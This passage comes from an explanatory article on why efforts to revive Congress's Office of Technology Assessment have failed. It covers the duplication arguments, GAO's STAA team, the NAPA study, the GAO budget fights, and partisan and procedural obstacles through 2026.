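The deadline presumably applies to quick questions rather than full assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes a fast track for urgent questions alongside longer studies. Even so, the deadline could be hard to meet. At OTA's old cost per employee on the payroll, $6 million would have paid for about 26 people in 2019 and would pay for fewer now. If every member could submit questions, each employee would serve more than 20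 members while also working on the longer studies. The one-year limit would make those studies harder, because an expert who joined at the start of a long assessment might have to leave before it was finished.

H.R. 10946 doesn't name a sum either, and Congress would still have to fund the office separately.

The sponsors have made AI a larger part of their case over time. *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge* (Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján, 2023) listed AI beside facial recognition, quantum computing and energy storage, and Takano singled out generative AI as the kind of fast-moving technology that called for an OTA. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) mentioned AI together with fusion energy and biotechnology, and Foster argued that AI has made independent advice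 more important than ever. Casten made an argument that does not depend on AI, saying he could judge energy technologies himself but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population.

As of December 6, 2026, no committee is known to have acted on H.R. 10946, and there is no known Senate version. The bill will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless its sponsors get it through both chambers or attach it to a must-pass bill that becomes law. They could reintroduce the same text the next day, but it would get a new number and a new committee referral, and they would have to sign up cosponsors again. They would also need a new Republican partner in the Senate, because Tillis did not run for reelection and leaves office on January 3.

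## Why has no attempt succeeded?

Opponents on the House floor mainly argued that other agencies already did OTA's work and that Congress could not afford to reopen it. Analysts have also pointed to distrust of the old office and weak demand for a new one, which opponents rarely mentioned on the floor. The substitute that Congress built at GAO explains more of the record than any of these reasons, because Democrats also preferred it when they first had the power to reopen OTA. But it does not fully explain why OTA received no money in 2021 and 2022.

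### Duplication

Members of Congress were complaining that OTA repeated other agencies' work before the Republican majority that closed the office took power. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's Legislative Branch subcommittee, said he had heard this complaint from colleagues so often that he had begun to doubt the need for the office, according to the Congressional Research Service.

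Jack Kingston made the same case in July 2004, against Rush Holt's proposal to give GAO $30 million for technology assessment. He cited the National Academies and their research arm, with hundreds of technically trained people, as well as 3,273 people at GAO and 729 at CRS. He said in the speech, which AIP quoted, that Congress had "not suffered" from losing OTA and had saved $274 million.

That figure looks too high. OTA's last budget was about $22 million, which comes to $198 million over the nine years from fiscal 1996 to 2004. Kingston may have assumed that the budget would have grown. If it had risen 4 percent a year from $22 million, ten years would have cost about $275 million, but the tenth year is fiscal 2005, whose budget the House was still debating. Cost was a weaker argument by 2018, when Mark Takano proposed $2.5 million, about 0.05 percent of the final legislative branch total.

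Kingston's headcounts don't show that anyone was doing OTA's work. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out in 1995 that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. Congress turned to the National Academies for a while, requesting 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, up from the usual 22 or so, but the number was back to normal by 2001–2002. The average Academies study took 18 months, often after six to nine months of arranging a contract, so it was no faster than an OTA assessment.

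In a May 2019 op-ed, Takano and Sean Casten answered the argument that OTA would duplicate the work of CRS and GAO: "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates" (quoted in Behrens 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*). In their view, the two existing agencies could describe what was already known, while OTA would produce new knowledge about what was coming. The House Appropriations Committee agreed that GAO's structure and culture limited its ability to replace OTA.

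The two agencies' work overlapped more than the slogan suggests. OTA also evaluated existing programs, including federal energy research, and GAO had by then published assessments of emerging technologies. Kingston's argument was weak in 2004, when GAO had completed only two assessments, but it grew stronger as Congress gave GAO more of the work.

### The substitute at GAO

In 2001 House and Senate negotiators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technology, and GAO consulted 35 outside experts before publishing a report on biometrics in November 2002. Senate appropriators wanted $1 million for three more studies, but the final law left out the money. GAO published one anyway, on cybersecurity, in May 2004. Two bills that year would have made technology assessment one of GAO's legal duties, but both died in committee.

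GAO's technology assessment work became permanent in fiscal 2008, when Congress provided $2.5 million for it. Congress gave no further direction for fiscal 2011 through 2014. Senate appropriators then began pressing GAO to expand the work.

The largest step came with H.R. 5895, the bill Takano had tried to amend in June 2018. It became law that September, and in the accompanying instructions its negotiators encouraged GAO to create "a new more prominent office" for science and technology. GAO had 180 days to submit a plan. The negotiators also ordered the outside study that NAPA conducted.

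GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in January 2019. It started with 49 staff and planned to reach 70 by the end of that fiscal year and as many as 140 later. Its head, Tim Persons, testified in December 2019 that the team had passed 70 staff; his testimony is printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020). In 2020, Zach Graves, a technology policy analyst, put the number at about 90 in *New CRS report offers an authoritative review of the current debate*. No later count has been found, so it is unclear whether STAA ever reached 140.

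Ninety people would be almost two-thirds of OTA's former staff, but STAA's staff also audit federal science programs and advise on engineering costs. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, less than one a year, while OTA delivered 22 in fiscal 1994. Persons told the committee that GAO was speeding up, with studies of gene editing and faked videos to come. GAO had also begun adding policy options to its assessments, as OTA had done.

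Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, testified at the same hearing that GAO still had work to do. GAO used fewer outside experts than OTA had and relied mostly on its own staff to review drafts. Both differences affect whether scientists and members of Congress trust the results.

GAO only partly replaced OTA, but it still made OTA harder to revive. Opponents of Takano's amendments in 2016 and 2018 could say that GAO was already doing the work, and members who wanted better advice could support GAO without defending a new agency. OTA's own supporters had helped build this alternative, Holt through his 2004 amendment and Debbie Wasserman Schultz through funding for GAO.

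### The NAPA study

Congress asked NAPA whether it needed a separate office for science and technology advice and whether one would duplicate existing services. A five-member panel oversaw the study. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the study's staff interviewed 127 people, including 24 current congressional staffers. Some congressional staff replied that they were too busy to talk. Bill Foster was the only sitting member of Congress who took part.

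The panel found that Congress needed more technical expertise but had fewer people to use it. Committee staffs had shrunk by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. The panel therefore recommended expanding CRS's quick answers and GAO's assessments. It also proposed a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser, who would help committees hire experts and watch for emerging issues. The fiscal 2026 legislative branch act does not fund such an office.

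The NAPA report said an agency like OTA would be a strong source of advice but hard to establish and vulnerable to the same politics that closed the original. After the report's release, panel members said they had not evaluated reviving OTA because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. Michael McCord, who spoke for the panel at the December 2019 hearing, said it would be wrong to conclude that NAPA thought OTA a terrible idea, but noted that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that."

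This reasoning was circular. Senate appropriators gave OTA nothing for fiscal 2020 because they were waiting for NAPA's advice, and NAPA set OTA aside because Congress had not funded it. NAPA's study is reasonable evidence of what congressional staff needed, but it cannot show that GAO would meet those needs better than OTA.

Takano's deputy chief of staff, Yuri Beckelman, objected that NAPA should not decide what Congress could defend politically. He thought members would find the proposed adviser harder to defend than an OTA with a bipartisan board.

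Graves and Daniel Schuman also criticized the study, in a paper for two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress. They agreed with NAPA that Congress's problem went beyond technology assessment and praised GAO's openness, but they doubted that GAO could adapt to questions about values or the distant future. They also found that NAPA had not explained how the adviser would choose topics, and that it had recommended strengthening CRS without comparing CRS's capacity with the requests it received. Graves called the failure to consider OTA the "fundamental problem." He had already argued for reviving the office, but the circularity is a flaw whether or not one supports OTA.

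### The attempt to halve GAO's budget

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by 48.8 percent, from $811.9 million to $415.4 million. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, said the cut would curb GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives" (quoted in Duffany 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*). GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress. Duffany, who writes for an advocacy group that favors reviving OTA, reported that GAO's technology assessments might end.

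Democrats on the subcommittee gave a different motive. They said the White House was angry that GAO was investigating whether the administration could withhold money Congress had approved, MeriTalk reported. The bill gives their claim some support, since it would have barred GAO from suing over withheld money without Congress's permission.

The proposed cut to GAO's funding never took effect. The Senate's bill and the final act of November 12, 2025, both kept it at $811.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's report on that year's bill, *Legislative Branch* (2026). In May 2026 the House committee proposed another, smaller cut, to $611.9 million for fiscal 2027. The Senate committee had not acted on its own version by the end of July.

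These proposals weaken the case for relying on GAO. Its technology assessment work can suffer in an unrelated fight over audits, and the House committee that once pointed to GAO as the alternative to OTA has twice voted to shrink it. But a revived OTA would depend on the same committee for its money and would be a much smaller agency. In 1995, Congress cut GAO's budget but eliminated OTA's entirely.

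### Distrust of the old office

OTA's early years gave critics some grounds for suspicion. Erica Goldman recounts in an October 2026 article for the Federation of American Scientists that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board later stopped hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep the office out of partisan fights.

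The best-known charge of bias concerned President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a critical paper on missile defense, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the program ahead of objective analysis. Gibbons had asked three analysts to review the paper, and they praised it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense. Holt later answered that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so.

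Heritage also judged OTA's quality controls to be as careful as those of its sister agencies, so this dispute is weak evidence that the whole office was biased. But a reputation for bias could hurt OTA even if undeserved. Participants in a 2018 Georgetown workshop listed perceived partisanship among OTA's weaknesses.

Critics such as Robert Walker also complained that reports could take 18 months or more, and this complaint was stronger. OTA did offer briefings, testimony and shorter papers in the meantime, and Holt argued that many of its reports stayed useful for years. Slowness is also easier to fix than distrust, and Takano tries to fix it in his redesign bills.

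Newt Gingrich has defended the closure only in general terms, criticizing how OTA operated and the quality of its advice. Others have suggested motives for the closure. *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (Mika, 2012) quotes Bruce Bartlett, a former official in the first Bush administration, who argued that expert staff stood in the way of Gingrich's "grandiose schemes." *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) blames a conservative movement infuriated by OTA's success. Neither explanation accounts for why Republicans such as Amo Houghton and Orrin Hatch tried to save the office, or why Ron Packard praised its work while closing it.

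In the revival debates, the Republicans who led the opposition talked mainly about cost, timing and GAO. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, came closest to accusing OTA of bias. In 2019 he recalled that many in his party had thought OTA was no longer unbiased, and he warned against looking at the past "with rose-colored glasses."

The claim that distrust still drives the opposition comes mostly from observers. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes "lingering doubts," particularly among conservatives, about whether OTA's model worked, whether it suits Congress now, and its political baggage. R Street wanted OTA back, so it had reason to study these doubts closely and little reason to invent them, but its account does not show how many members voted no because of them.

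### When Democrats controlled Congress

The floor votes split mostly along party lines, with most Democrats voting for OTA and nearly all Republicans voting against it. But Republican opposition is only part of the explanation, because OTA got no money even when Democrats controlled both chambers, in 2007–2010 and 2021–2022.

In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee reported that it had decided against a separate office "owing to budget constraints" and that GAO's professional, nonpartisan work met the need. House appropriators also chose to fund GAO. Democrats with the power to revive OTA chose GAO instead and gave some of the same reasons as Republicans.

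Budget constraints cannot explain the failures in the second period. Legislative branch funding rose 11.7 percent in fiscal 2022 and another 16.5 percent, or $975 million, in fiscal 2023. The $6 million that the House committee proposed for OTA in 2019 would have been less than 1 percent of the fiscal 2023 increase. Some members of Congress also remained interested in OTA. Graves reported that 24 senators and 57 representatives had signed letters in 2020 asking for OTA money for fiscal 2021.

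Senate Republicans could have filibustered a spending bill that funded OTA in 2021 or 2022, but the funding never advanced far enough for them to try. By then STAA was growing as the NAPA study had advised, which may be why Democratic appropriators did not pursue the funding further.

### Weak demand

Goldman argues that OTA "ultimately closed because of a lack of demand" and that too few members ever used it. Drawing on research about how scientific advice influences decisions, she says that advice must be credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to the decisions its recipients are making. In her view, OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

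Judging by its output, OTA had enough work, and a House subcommittee that reviewed the office in 1977 and 1978 found its work useful and relied upon. But ordinary members could not request studies themselves, so they had little personal reason to defend the office. Goldman's argument therefore explains why OTA had few defenders more convincingly than it supports the claim that Congress did not want its reports.

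Events after 1995 give her some support. Requests to the National Academies soon fell back to normal, and GAO went four fiscal years without any instructions on technology assessment. The Congressional Research Service cautions that members may have stopped asking the Academies because the reports came too late or did not suit them, rather than because they had lost interest in science.

Demand for reports is also different from demand for the office, which many members seem to support, but few strongly. Takano's amendment won 195 votes in 2018, but only 34 representatives signed the letter he led in May 2025 asking for $6 million for fiscal 2026. Voting takes a few minutes, while getting money into a bill requires members to use influence with appropriators that they could use for something else.

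AI may be changing this. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that Congress must "dramatically increase" its base knowledge to legislate on AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). So far, H.R. 10946 is the main sign that such concern is producing support for OTA in particular.

### Offsets, missing floor votes and the Senate

All five floor amendments to fund OTA would have taken the money from accounts for Congress's buildings, which gave opponents a second argument against them. But these offsets probably decided few votes. Holt's amendments lost by different margins even though they used the same offset, and the $6 million for OTA in the 2019 committee bill still failed even though it needed no floor offset.

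A bigger obstacle since 2018 is that OTA's supporters have often had no House bill to amend on the floor. The House voted on its own version of the legislative branch bill every year for fiscal 2015 through 2019, but in only three of the seven years for fiscal 2020 through 2026, according to a timeline in the Congressional Research Service's report on the fiscal 2027 bill, *Legislative Branch* (2026). In the other four years, Congress settled legislative branch funding in larger packages. This may be one reason that nobody is known to have offered an OTA amendment since Takano's in 2018.

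The Senate has offered even fewer chances to revive OTA. After 2005 it passed its own version of the bill only in 2009, 2018 and 2025, and there has been no known Senate floor vote on OTA funding since 1995. Senate appropriators have repeatedly preferred GAO, including in 2019, when they funded the growth of GAO's STAA and gave OTA nothing.

Each chamber customarily accepts the other's spending on its own operations, which makes it easier for the House to fund projects such as its modernization account. That custom would not cover OTA, because OTA would serve both chambers, so the House would have to persuade senators to fund it as well.
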